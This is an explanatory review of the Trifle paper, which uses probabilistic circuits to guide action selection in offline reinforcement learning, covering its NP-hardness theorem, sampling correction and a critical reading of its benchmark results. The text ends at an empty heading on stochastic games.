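# Tractable inference in offline reinforcement learning: the Trifle paper by Liu, Liu, Van den Broeck and Liang

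## Offline reinforcement learning with sequence models, and what a probabilistic circuit is

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how a program can learn to act well from a fixed log of past behaviour, without new trial and error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed one method, Trifle (Tractable Inference for Offline RL), in *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They also diagnosed why an earlier family of methods, which fit a model to the log and then extract actions from it, underperforms. They argue that the fitted model often holds enough information to tell good actions from bad ones, but that the extraction goes wrong because it requires probabilities the model cannot compute efficiently. Trifle adds a second model, called a probabilistic circuit, that can compute these probabilities efficiently.

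### Learning from a fixed log

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In offline reinforcement learning, the program never acts while it learns. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as a case where this may be the only option, since no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

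A study of septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, provides an example of such a log. Doctors treat septic shock first with norepinephrine, and they disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the hospital records of 3,608 patients in California to derive a rule for when to add it. They divided each stay into one-hour steps, for at most 120 hours. The state at each step consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and similar measurements, and the action was to start vasopressin or not. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function and other signs. The doctors who treated these patients were the behaviour policy, the usual term for whatever chose the actions in the log.

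One patient's stay is a trajectory: a state, an action and a reward, then the next state, and so on to the end. For a run of n steps, the return-to-go at step t is the sum of the rewards still to come:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

If the rewards over three hours were 2, −1 and 5, the returns-to-go would be 6, 4 and 5. (Many researchers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor; Kalimouttou and colleagues used 0.99 per hour.) The label is easy to compute from a finished run, but it measures what followed under the doctors' choices, and a better policy might have achieved more from the same hour.

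A learned policy becomes risky when it departs from the logged decisions. In records from 227 other hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians had started it in 31%. For at least 56% of the patients, the rule therefore recommended a drug that the doctors never gave, and the records cannot show what would have happened if they had. Levine and colleagues describe such "what if" questions as the core of the offline problem. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule did have lower odds of dying in hospital (an odds ratio of 0.81), but unrecorded differences between patients could account for some of that. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better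 than clinicians do.

Many algorithms learn to predict the value of each action and then choose the action with the highest prediction. When the log contains few examples of an action, the prediction is an extrapolation, and some extrapolations will be far too high. Choosing the highest prediction favours these overestimates, and an offline algorithm cannot correct them by trying the actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that the errors can spread when the algorithm uses its own estimates as targets for further learning.

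The problem remains even if the learner is told the best action for every recorded state. Levine and colleagues consider such a learner that still makes mistakes at a small rate ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best possible upper bound on its total number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can instead be told the best action for states that its own policy reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. With one mistake in a thousand over 120 steps, H²ε is 14.4 and Hε is 0.12. The gap arises because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where further mistakes become likely.

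Most offline methods address this by keeping the new policy close to the recorded actions, or by lowering the predicted value of actions that the log does not support. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this line of work up to recent policies built on diffusion and flow models, which are also used to generate images.

### Two ways to get actions out of a sequence model

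In 2021 two groups of researchers instead trained models on the log much as language models are trained on text. A Transformer, the neural network behind modern language models, can learn to predict each element of a trajectory from the elements before it. The result is a sequence model, which describes how probable whole trajectories are. It models both the good and bad behavior in the log, so a further step has to turn it into a policy, and the two groups chose different steps.

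*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents each run as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. It trains a network to predict each action from the return-to-go, the state and recent history (30 steps in most of its Atari games). To use the network, one enters a desired return. The network produces an action, and the program carries it out, subtracts the reward from the target and repeats the process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as plain imitation of the log with return-to-go as an extra input.

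In the smallest example from Chen and colleagues, an agent on a graph receives −1 for every step it spends away from a goal node, so a short path has a high return. They trained the network only on random walks. When they biased it towards the highest possible return at each node, it produced shortest paths, even though it had seen no expert demonstrations. The method is less reliable when outcomes are partly random, because an action can occasionally precede a high return and still be a poor choice on average.

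The Trajectory Transformer, introduced by Janner, Li and Levine (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, predicts all the states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go in a run. It rounds each number into one of a fixed set of bins, so that a state with N components, an action with M components and a reward become N + M + 1 tokens. It then plans by beam search, a procedure borrowed from language processing. The search extends a small set of partial futures with likely next steps and keeps those with the highest total of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. After a few rounds, the program carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the new state and plans again.

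The candidate actions come from the same model of the log, so they tend to resemble recorded actions, which gives some protection against the extrapolation problem. But the search can only choose among the actions sampled from the model. If one action in a hundred is good, twenty independent draws will miss all the good ones about 82% of the time.

Both methods are now part of the field's history. *DT-JEPA* (October 2026) lists several descendants of the Decision Transformer, including versions that take a demonstration as a prompt or condition on future states instead of returns. Omori, Dong and Ross questioned how much the original added in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). They discarded the worst runs from the log, trained a simple network to imitate the rest, and matched or beat the Decision Transformer on tasks with sparse rewards.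 The two 2021 methods matter here because Trifle builds on them and the paper uses them to make its case.

### Where left-to-right prediction becomes expensive

A model that predicts left to right relies on the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network computes each factor on the right. One run of the network takes the sequence so far and gives the probabilities of the next element, and multiplying the factors gives the probability of a complete sequence. Drawing a random sequence is also easy. Marginal probabilities, the probabilities of some variables after summing over all values of the others, are hard to compute. Peharz (2026) makes the same distinction for models of this type in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*.

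Suppose one wants to know how two successive actions relate to the reward after the second, whatever state comes between them. Leaving out the first reward for brevity, the marginal is

P(s₁, a₁, a₂, r₂) = Σ P(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, r₂), summed over every possible s₂.

The middle state s₂ comes before a₂ and r₂ in the sequence, so the network needs a value for s₂ before it can predict them. If a state has ten components with 100 possible values each, the sum over middle states has 10²⁰ terms. A Transformer's prediction depends on the whole preceding sequence in a complicated way, and there is no general method for sharing computation between the terms. One can instead average over a sample of middle states, as the Trajectory Transformer in effect does. Liu and colleagues point out that the error in these averages can build up over several steps when the environment is random.

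The same problem arises within a single action. A walking robot's action may consist of six joint forces, which the model generates one after another. To choose the first force well, we would like to know the probability of a high return given that force alone. Computing it means summing over the other five forces, which have 10¹⁰ combinations if each can take 100 values. Trifle needs to compute such a probability for every component of the action.

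Some models let a program compute the sum without enumerating every term. In a hidden Markov model, each element depends on the past only through a hidden state, so the program can sum over one position at a time, and its running time is proportional to the length of the sequence. Probabilistic circuits make similarly efficient sums possible for a much wider class of models.

### Probabilistic circuits

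A probabilistic circuit is a network of simple calculations that computes a probability. It has three kinds of node:

- An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, and outputs the probability of that variable's observed value.
- A product node multiplies the outputs of the nodes below it, which amounts to treating their variables as independent.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of the nodes below it, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. It represents a mixture of several distributions.

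A program evaluates a probabilistic circuit from the input nodes upwards, and the number at the top node, the root, is the probability of the whole observation. Peharz writes that researchers at UCLA introduced the name "probabilistic circuit" to unite older models such as arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks.

To compute marginals efficiently, a circuit must satisfy two properties that restrict which variables each node covers. Decomposability requires the branches below any product node to have no variables in common. Smoothness requires the branches below any sum node to cover the same variables. When a circuit satisfies both, a program can sum out a variable by setting every input node for that variable to 1 and evaluating the circuit once, in time proportional to the number of connections.

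Setting a variable's input nodes to 1 sums over its values because the summation can be moved down through the circuit. Summing over a mixture gives the same result as mixing the sums, so at a sum node the summation moves into every branch. At a product node, decomposability ensures that only one branch contains the variable, so the summation moves into that branch and leaves the others unchanged. When it reaches the input nodes, the probabilities of all the variable's values add up to 1. Without decomposability, this method fails. If a product node multiplied two distributions over the same yes-or-no variable, say (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the true sum would be 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, but setting both inputs to 1 would give 1.

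A circuit with two variables illustrates the procedure. One variable records whether the agent took action A, the other whether the return was high. The root mixes two components with weights 0.6 and 0.4. In the first component, action A has probability 0.9 and a high return has probability 0.8. In the second, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

| Probability wanted | First component | Second component | Root |
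|---|---|---|---|
| A and a high return | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.44 |
| A, whatever the return | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| A high return, whatever the action | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 |

A conditional probability is a ratio of two such results. The probability of a high return given A is 0.44/0.62, or about 0.71, compared with 0.52 when the action is unknown. The action and the return are independent within each component, but they are dependent in the mixture because observing A raises the probability of the first component, where high returns are common, from 0.6 to about 0.87. A circuit made of very simple parts can therefore represent dependence. The 0.71 is the probability of a high return among runs in which A occurred. As with the vasopressin records, it does not by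 itself establish that choosing A would cause a high return.

The two rules reduce a circuit's expressiveness, meaning how closely it can fit the data. Peharz notes that a circuit can approximate any distribution, but that some distributions that other models can represent compactly would need an exponentially large circuit. Inference is also exact only for the distribution the circuit has learned, which will be the wrong one if the circuit fits the log badly. Trifle therefore keeps the Transformer to propose actions and uses the circuit to adjust the proposals.

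### The authors and the versions of the paper

The paper grew more out of research on circuits than on control. Van den Broeck directs the Statistical and Relational Artificial Intelligence lab at UCLA, where Anji Liu was then a doctoral student. Xuejie Liu and Yitao Liang worked at Peking University, and Liang also describes himself as a member of the UCLA lab. Xuejie Liu and Anji Liu contributed equally. A Chinese national science and technology programme, two programmes of DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

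Much of Trifle's method came from earlier work. Anji Liu and Van den Broeck published the circuit layout it uses, the hidden Chow-Liu tree, in 2021. With Honghua Zhang, they then developed latent variable distillation, which Trifle also uses, to set a circuit's starting parameters from the internal representations of a Transformer. dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists a 2023 paper by the same four authors as Trifle on transferring what deep generative models learn into circuits. The four claim the application as new, describing Trifle as the first demonstration of tractable models on complex offline RL tasks.

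The argument changed between versions. The abstract of the October 2023 version, *Expressive Modeling Is Insufficient for Offline RL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), gave tractability "an equally important role" beside expressiveness. The final abstract calls the role "important" and no longer mentions a consensus that more expressive models perform better, though the final introduction still contains the words "equally important". That stronger claim would require measuring and comparing both contributions, whereas showing that adding tractability improves results is enough to establish that it is important. The final version also adds a second random environment, FrozenLake, to the original Taxi task.

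## The theoretical argument: which questions become exact and which stay hard

Trifle looks for actions that are common in the log and also have a high expected return. Let s be the current state, a an action, V the return that follows, and v a threshold. Liu and colleagues define the distribution they would like to draw from as

p(a | s, E[V] ≥ v) = p(a | s) / Z if E[V | s, a] ≥ v, and 0 otherwise.

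Here p(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy chose a in state s, and E[V | s, a] is the average return that followed. The definition removes every action whose average return is too low and keeps the others in their logged proportions. The normaliser Z is the total probability of the remaining actions. An action that never occurs in the log has probability zero, which guards against extrapolation.

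### Expected returns and lucky returns

A simpler approach conditions on the return itself, as the Decision Transformer does. Suppose that action A gives a return of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, that action B always gives 30, and that both are equally common in the log. Every run with a return of at least 50 used A, so a program that conditions on such a return always picks A and gets 10 on average. If the program instead requires an expected return of at least 20, it rules out A and always picks B, which gives 30.

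The two conditions agree when the environment, the rewards and the behaviour policy are all deterministic, because each action in a given state then has only one possible return. The behaviour policy matters because the return-to-go also depends on later actions.

### Why the target is hard to compute

Theorem 1, the paper's only theorem, shows that computing this target, p(a | s, E[V] ≥ v), is NP-hard even for Naive Bayes, one of the simplest probability models. In this model, the components of the action are independent of each other once the return is known. The model is a very small probabilistic circuit, with one sum node above one product node for each possible return, and every marginal is easy to compute. NP-hardness means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

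The proof uses a member of that family, the number partition problem: given some positive whole numbers, can one split them into two groups with equal sums? For each number n, the proof creates one yes-or-no component of an action. The return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the return is 1, the component is "yes" with probability eⁿ/(1 + eⁿ), and if the return is 0, with probability 1/(1 + eⁿ). (The paper prints these two the other way round, which is harmless because the argument is symmetric.)

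Each action now splits the numbers into a "yes" group and a "no" group. Let D be the sum of the "yes" group minus the sum of the "no" group. By Bayes' rule, the action's expected return is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ), which is at least 2/3 exactly when D is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Since D is a whole number, the test with v = 2/3 is equivalent to D ≥ 1.

Z is therefore the probability that D is positive. Swapping every "yes" and "no" reverses the sign of D and leaves the probability of the action unchanged, so positive and negative values of D are equally likely:

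Z = ½ · (1 − P(D = 0))

If an equal split exists, P(D = 0) is above zero, so Z is below one half; otherwise Z is exactly one half. Computing Z would therefore solve the partition problem.

The numbers {1, 1, 2} can be split into two sets with equal sums, {1, 1} and {2}. Two actions correspond to this split, each with probability 0.0637, so Z = ½ · (1 − 0.1274), or about 0.436. The numbers {1, 1, 1} have an odd total, so they have no equal split and Z is exactly 0.5.

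So even a circuit that computes every marginal exactly cannot, in general, compute the distribution that Liu and colleagues want. The test on the expectation makes this hard. A program can easily check whether one complete action passes, but to compute the distribution it would have to know which of exponentially many actions pass.

This worst-case result has limited practical relevance. Dynamic programming solves the partition problem quickly when the numbers are small, so hard cases need very large ones. For n = 1,000, the construction already involves a probability below 10⁻⁴³⁴, so the proof assumes that the model stores logarithms. A model fitted to a robot's log is unlikely to contain such extreme values.

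The theorem is also about computing exact probabilities, and drawing a sample can be much easier. A program can draw actions from p(a | s), compute the expected return of each, and discard those that don't meet the condition. The remaining actions follow the target distribution exactly, and finding each one takes 1/Z draws on average. For {1, 1, 2}, that is about 2.3 draws. The number grows as good actions become rarer, and Trifle's main technique reduces it.

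### How Trifle chooses an action

Trifle builds an action one component at a time. For component i, it multiplies two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̃(aᵢ | s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) ∝ p_Transformer(aᵢ | s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · p_circuit(V ≥ v | s, a₁…aᵢ)

The first factor measures how likely the candidate value is given the components already chosen. The second, the correction term, is the circuit's probability that the return reaches v given those components and the candidate value. The circuit computes this term by summing over all possible values of the remaining components.

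Suppose an action has two binary components and a uniform prior, so that each of the four actions has probability 0.25. Action (1,1) has a 0.9 chance of a high return, and each of the others has a 0.1 chance. If the first component is 1, the chance of a high return is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5. If it is 0, the chance is 0.1. Trifle therefore picks 1 for the first component with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.833. After that choice, the second component has weights of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 0, so Trifle picks 1 again with probability 0.9. The probability of picking (1,1) is therefore 0.833 × 0.9 = 0.75.

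Bayes' rule applied to whole actions gives the same answer, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.75. The two calculations agree in general when both factors come from the same model. A program that corrected only the second component would pick (1,1) with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The correction reduces wasted draws but does not eliminate them. With six binary components and still only one good action, uncorrected sampling finds that action once in 64 draws, and corrected sampling finds it once in 8.

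*Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) had already multiplied a prior by a return probability, using one neural network for the action and another for the return given the complete action. Trifle's circuit also computes return probabilities for incomplete actions, so Trifle can use them to guide its choice of the first component before it chooses the others.

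### The threshold

The correction term conditions on a high return, the same condition that selected the lucky action A above, so a lot depends on v. Trifle sets it adaptively, from the circuit's prediction of the returns available in the current state. The appendix gives the formula

v = the largest r for which p(V ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. Read literally, this is a low bar. With ε = 0.2, at least 80% of predicted returns reach v. If the two models agree on how common each value of a component is, the correction can then raise the probability of any value by at most a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25).

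Liu and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues for the adaptive threshold, but Ding and colleagues' formula has δ where Trifle's has 1 − ε. With δ = 0.1, Ding and colleagues chose a return that only about the top tenth of predictions reach. Their scores improved as they lowered δ, although they warned that too small a value could demand returns outside the data. The example command in the README of Trifle's released code, *Trifle (Tractable Inference for Offline RL)*, sets an option named "top_ratio" to 0.15, which also suggests a high threshold. The printed 1 − ε is therefore probably a mistake for ε, though the option's name does not prove how the code uses it.

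In the example of A and B, returns of 0, 30 and 100 have probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. The choice of threshold decides which action Trifle proposes:

| Rule for the threshold | v | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 15% of returns | 30 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Top 5% of returns | 100 | 1 | 0 |

At the strictest setting, Trifle would propose only the lucky action, A, so a later check on expected returns could reject A but could not choose B instead.

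### From proposals to a decision

In the paper's general description, the program next rejects any proposed action whose expected return is below v. The circuit can compute this expectation exactly for a complete action. A beam search like the Trajectory Transformer's then extends the remaining proposals with further sampled actions and keeps the sequences with the highest expected return. The program carries out the first action of the best sequence and replans.

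The pseudocode in the appendix differs slightly. It applies the correction term only to the first action of each sequence and draws later actions from the sequence model. It also has no separate rejection test, since keeping only the best sequences serves the same purpose.

The stated target would leave all acceptable actions in the same proportions as in the log. The search goes further and chooses the candidate with the highest prediction, so it again favours overestimates, although only among candidates that resemble the log.

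### Looking several steps ahead

So far V has been the return-to-go label, and Liu and colleagues call this version single-step Trifle. The label is unreliable when the behaviour policy was poor. Suppose a taxi driver in the log reaches a passenger's corner but picks the passenger up only one time in ten, earning 20 for a pickup and nothing otherwise. The label for driving to the corner averages 2, but driving there and then picking up the passenger is worth 20.

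Multi-step Trifle therefore adds up the predicted rewards over k steps and uses the label only after that:

Vᵐ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + Rₜ₊ₖ

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. Trifle can therefore compute the expected return using only the distributions of each reward and of the final return-to-go, given the current state and the planned actions. The circuit sums out the states in between, which a Transformer would have to sample.

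Liu and colleagues obtain all the distributions from one pass up the circuit and one pass down, instead of the k + 1 runs needed to evaluate each term separately. The downward pass starts with a weight of 1 at the root. A product node passes its full weight to every branch, and a sum node divides its weight in proportion to what each branch contributed to its value in the upward pass. In the two-component circuit of the previous section, when action A is observed, the first component receives 0.87 of the weight and the second receives 0.13. The chance of a high return is then 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.1, or 0.71, as before.

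### Where the exactness ends

The circuit computes some of the quantities in this procedure exactly, and Trifle approximates the others.

| Quantity | How Trifle obtains it |
|---|---|
| Chance that the return-to-go reaches v, given part of an action | Exactly |
| Expected return-to-go of a complete action | Exactly |
| Expected multi-step return of an action sequence | Exactly |
| Chance that the multi-step return reaches v | By assuming that the rewards are independent |
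| The target distribution itself | By corrected sampling and selection |

Trifle makes the independence assumption because the probability that the return reaches a threshold depends on how the rewards vary together. Liu and colleagues write that the assumption introduces no error in deterministic environments. This is true when the whole action sequence is fixed, because every reward is then fixed too. But the correction term also applies to partial sequences, where the later actions can still vary together.

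Suppose a log records two drivers equally often in a deterministic town. After the same first action, the skilled driver earns 10 twice and the other earns nothing. The probability of a total of at least 20 is 0.5, but a program that treats the two rewards as independent would calculate 0.25. The expected total is 10 either way, so the error doesn't affect the final comparison of expected returns, but it may worsen the proposals being compared.

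A second approximation comes from multiplying probabilities from two different models. The circuit averages over the rest of the action using its own distribution, which may differ from the Transformer's. In the example with two binary components, suppose that when the first component is 1, the Transformer gives the second only a 10% probability of being 1, while the circuit still gives it 50%. Trifle then picks (1,1) with probability 0.42, whereas Bayes' rule with the Transformer's prior gives 0.32. The mismatch happens to help here, but the result is no longer the conditional distribution of either model.

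The exact answers hold only for the distribution the circuit has learned. Trifle's circuit models short windows of a run, with each continuous number sorted into one of 100 bins. Liu and colleagues call Trifle's dependence on the circuit's accuracy a major limitation.

### When later actions reveal luck

The multi-step estimate would have a further problem even if the circuit fitted the logged data perfectly. The logged actions depended on the states the behaviour policy encountered along the way, so conditioning on a later action also gives information about the states before it.

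Suppose a taxi is about to drive up to a traffic light that will be green or red with equal probability. The logged driver goes on green, for a reward of 10, and waits on red, for a reward of 0. Going on red would give a reward of −10. In the log, the expected reward given the plan "drive up, then go" is 10, because the driver goes only on green. But a driver who commits to going before seeing the light has an expected reward of ½ · 10 + ½ · (−10) = 0.

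With s₁ for the present state, s₂ for the state of the light, a₁ for driving up and a₂ for going, the two calculations are:

- Conditioning on the plan: Σ P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, a₂) · E[r | s₂, a₂]
- Committing to the plan: Σ P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · E[r | s₂, a₂]

The circuit computes the first sum exactly. The second sum weights the lights by how often they occur after a₁ alone. Each of its terms multiplies two conditional probabilities that share s₂, so the sum contains a ratio that a single pass through the circuit does not compute. In this example, the log also contains no record of what happens on red.

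*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a general form of this error, in which a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. These "delusions" arise when a hidden factor influences both the logged actions and what follows. Treating actions as interventions fixes the problem, which does not occur without hidden factors. The light is recorded in the log, but it acts as a hidden factor when the circuit sums it out.

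Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, analyse the same difficulty for learned values of short action sequences. A sequence that succeeded by luck can have the same value as one that succeeds reliably. They call a log open-loop consistent if replaying its action sequences, without reacting to what happens along the way, leads to nearly the same states as in the log. If this holds only on average over the sequences, the policy that picks the highest-valued sequence can lose almost half of the largest possible return, even when the log contains optimal behaviour. They bound the loss for logs where it holds for every sequence. Their proofs concern Q-learning, but the values have the same conditional form as Trifle's.

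Averaging over later actions avoids the error. If the program samples the second action from its distribution in the log, given s₁ and a₁, half the samples are "go", worth 10, and half are "wait", worth 0. The average is 5, the correct value for a driver who will watch the light as the logged driver did. Trifle's pseudocode samples later actions this way, but it scores each sampled sequence separately. The beam search then repeats the error by keeping the "go" sequence, which has the highest score, 10.

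Because Trifle replans after every action, the taxi would not run the red light, but it could still take the wrong road. If a detour had a guaranteed value of 7, the search would choose the road with the light, which it values at 10 but which yields 5 on average. Li and colleagues prove that carrying out only the first action and then replanning is nearly optimal under certain conditions. One condition is that outcomes vary little after a given first action within each source of data. The taxi example does not meet it, because outcomes at the light range from 0 to 10.

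The correct value of 5 is the average over the light's colours, with the best response chosen for each colour. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) argues more generally that planning in a random environment is a distinct kind of inference, which does not exactly match computing marginals or finding the most probable outcome, so exact marginals help a planner but are not all it needs. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, trace a similar optimism to modelling states and actions as a single sequence. They train separate models of the policy and the world, and search for behaviour that works well across several possible futures.

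The objection does not apply to single-step Trifle when it judges one action in a state it can observe, nor does it apply in a deterministic environment, where there are no chance outcomes to reveal. The multi-step version is mainly for stochastic environments. In the paper's taxi task, each attempted move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, and the agent that produced the log chose its next action after seeing where it had ended up.

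## The authors' experiments and what they can show

### Good predictions, mediocre actions

Before testing Trifle, Liu and colleagues looked for evidence that existing sequence models predict returns well but choose actions badly. They used logs of robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Across six of these logs, the Trajectory Transformer's predicted returns rose with the returns it went on to earn. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can tell rewarding actions from the rest.

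The correlation could have another cause. A robot about to fall will receive little further reward whatever it does next. A model can therefore predict the returns of whole runs well even if it can't correctly rank the actions in any one state, as it must to choose among them.

Their other measure, the inference-time optimality score, concerns single choices. They compute it in four steps:

1. The method picks an action in the current state.
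2. An auxiliary Transformer predicts the distribution of returns from that state.
3. Another auxiliary Transformer predicts the average return after the chosen action.
4. The score is the share of the predicted distribution that lies at or below that average.

If the possible returns are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, all equally likely, an action with an expected return of 40 scores 0.8. A run's score is the average over its steps. The Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer averaged about 0.7 in most settings, and Trifle scored higher. Runs with low scores tended to earn low returns.

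How bad a score of 0.7 is depends on why returns vary. If the action alone determined the return, a random draw from the log would score 0.5 on average and the best of 20 draws about 0.95, so 0.7 would be poor for a method that searches through many candidates. But if every action in a state had the same symmetric distribution of returns, even the best action would score 0.5. The maximum of 1.0 may therefore be unattainable in many states.

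Both auxiliary models also learned from the same log. If they overrate a rare action, a method that picks it gets a high score. In the appendix, the authors describe drawing the action from each method's policy and do not mention the Trajectory Transformer's beam search. If they left the search out, the score measures the actions the model proposes, and the ones the search would select may be better.

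### Nine locomotion tasks

The main test uses three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with three logs for each. The "medium" logs hold a million steps from a partly trained agent. The "medium-replay" logs hold all the steps the agent took while it was learning, and the "medium-expert" logs mix expert runs with poorer ones. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to a well-trained agent.

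Liu and colleagues added single-step Trifle to the Trajectory Transformer (TT), the Decision Transformer (DT), and a variant of TT whose return-to-go labels come from IQL, a method that learns the values of actions. They ran Trifle with 12 random seeds, except with DT, where they used as many seeds as the original DT paper. They copied the other methods' scores from the original papers. The last column below gives the best score among five further methods.

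| Log | TT | TT + Trifle | TT with IQL labels | Same + Trifle | DT | DT + Trifle | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 95.0 | 95.1 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110.0 | 113.0 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 107.6 | – | 111.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 101.9 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 109.6 | 108.1 | 108.6 | 110.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 46.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
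| Hopper medium | 61.1 | 67.1 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 67.6 | – | 79.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 79.0 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 41.9 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 48.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 91.5 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 82.7 | – | 100.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 82.6 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 66.6 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Average | 78.9 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 74.7 | – | |

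Trifle raised the score in all 24 comparisons, which is the best evidence in the paper that the correction term helps. The gains over TT range from 7.4 points on Walker2d medium-expert to 0.1 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the difference is smaller than the spread between seeds. The IQL labels, which the authors describe as more accurate, lowered TT's average by 4.6 points, mostly because of Hopper, and TT with these labels stayed below plain TT even when Trifle was added.

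The DT column has three gaps because the authors left out the Hopper results, where their modified network could not match the original Decision Transformer's scores. They had changed the network's output layer because the original outputs one definite action, while Trifle needs a probability for every value of each action component. In the six remaining comparisons, the baseline is the original network, so the differences combine the effect of the new output layer with that of the circuit.

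Liu et al. claim 7 state-of-the-art scores out of 9 in the abstract, but the table supports only 6. On Walker2d medium-expert, Trifle's best score is 109.6, while TD3+BC, which combines value learning with imitation, scores 110.1. The six wins also come from two versions of Trifle combined. Against all the methods without Trifle, TT with Trifle wins four tasks, and the version with IQL labels wins three.

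Trifle's average of 83.1 is the highest in the table, ahead of 81.8 for Decision Diffuser, which generates plans with a diffusion model. But the 2023 version of the paper also included a method by Ding and colleagues that averages 83.2. In that version, Liu and colleagues reported that Trifle beat this method on five of the nine tasks and lost on four. If the table still included it, the number of tasks on which Trifle scores best would fall to five, because Ding and colleagues' method scores 95.2 on HalfCheetah medium-expert. The 0.1 difference in averages means nothing by itself, but the scores show that a method built from two neural networks, with no circuit, can reach the same level on these tasks.

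The authors also compared Trifle with the Q-learning Decision Transformer, which uses value learning to correct the return labels, on six of the logs. Trifle scored higher on all six. The gap ranged from 0.6 points on Hopper medium, which is well within the spread, to 45.7 points on Hopper medium-replay.

### Search and thresholds

TT with Trifle still relies on beam search. To see how much the search contributes, Liu and colleagues repeated one task, HalfCheetah medium-replay, with weaker beam searches. A search's width is the number of candidate sequences it keeps, and its horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead.

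| Search | TT | TT + Trifle |
|---|---|---|
| None: carry out the first sampled action | 31.2 ± 3.4 | 36.7 ± 1.8 |
| Horizon 1, width 32 | 33.6 ± 3.0 | 39.6 ± 0.7 |
| Horizon 5, width 4 | 38.7 ± 0.3 | 43.4 ± 0.3 |
| Horizon 5, width 8 | 42.9 ± 0.4 | 43.5 ± 0.3 |
| Horizon 5, width 16 | 42.5 ± 1.9 | 42.6 ± 1.6 |
| Horizon 5, width 32 | 41.9 ± 2.5 | 45.0 ± 0.3 |

The test without a search best isolates the effect of the correction term, which adds 5.5 points there. The widest search adds 10.7 points to TT without the correction, and the search and the correction together add 13.8. A better search can therefore achieve part of what the correction does. At search widths of 8 and 16, Trifle leads TT by only 0.6 and 0.1 points.

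The authors also varied ε, which sets the adaptive threshold. On the same task, four values of ε gave scores from 42.6 to 45.0, all above TT's 41.9, and they report the highest in the main table. They chose ε for each environment by trying several values, but do not say how they scored them. If they ran each one in the simulator, the tuning used the trial and error that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

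Replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed one made little difference when the fixed one was high. The 100 bins for returns hold equal shares of the data, so bin 90 marks roughly the top tenth. A threshold fixed at that bin scored 44.8 on HalfCheetah medium-replay and 109.1 on Walker2d medium-expert, against 45.0 and 109.3 for the adaptive rule. Lowering it to bin 30 reduced the Walker2d score by 11 points. On HalfCheetah the score fell to 39.5 at bin 80 but was 44.9 at bin 70, which looks more like noise than an effect of the threshold.

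### Two games with random outcomes

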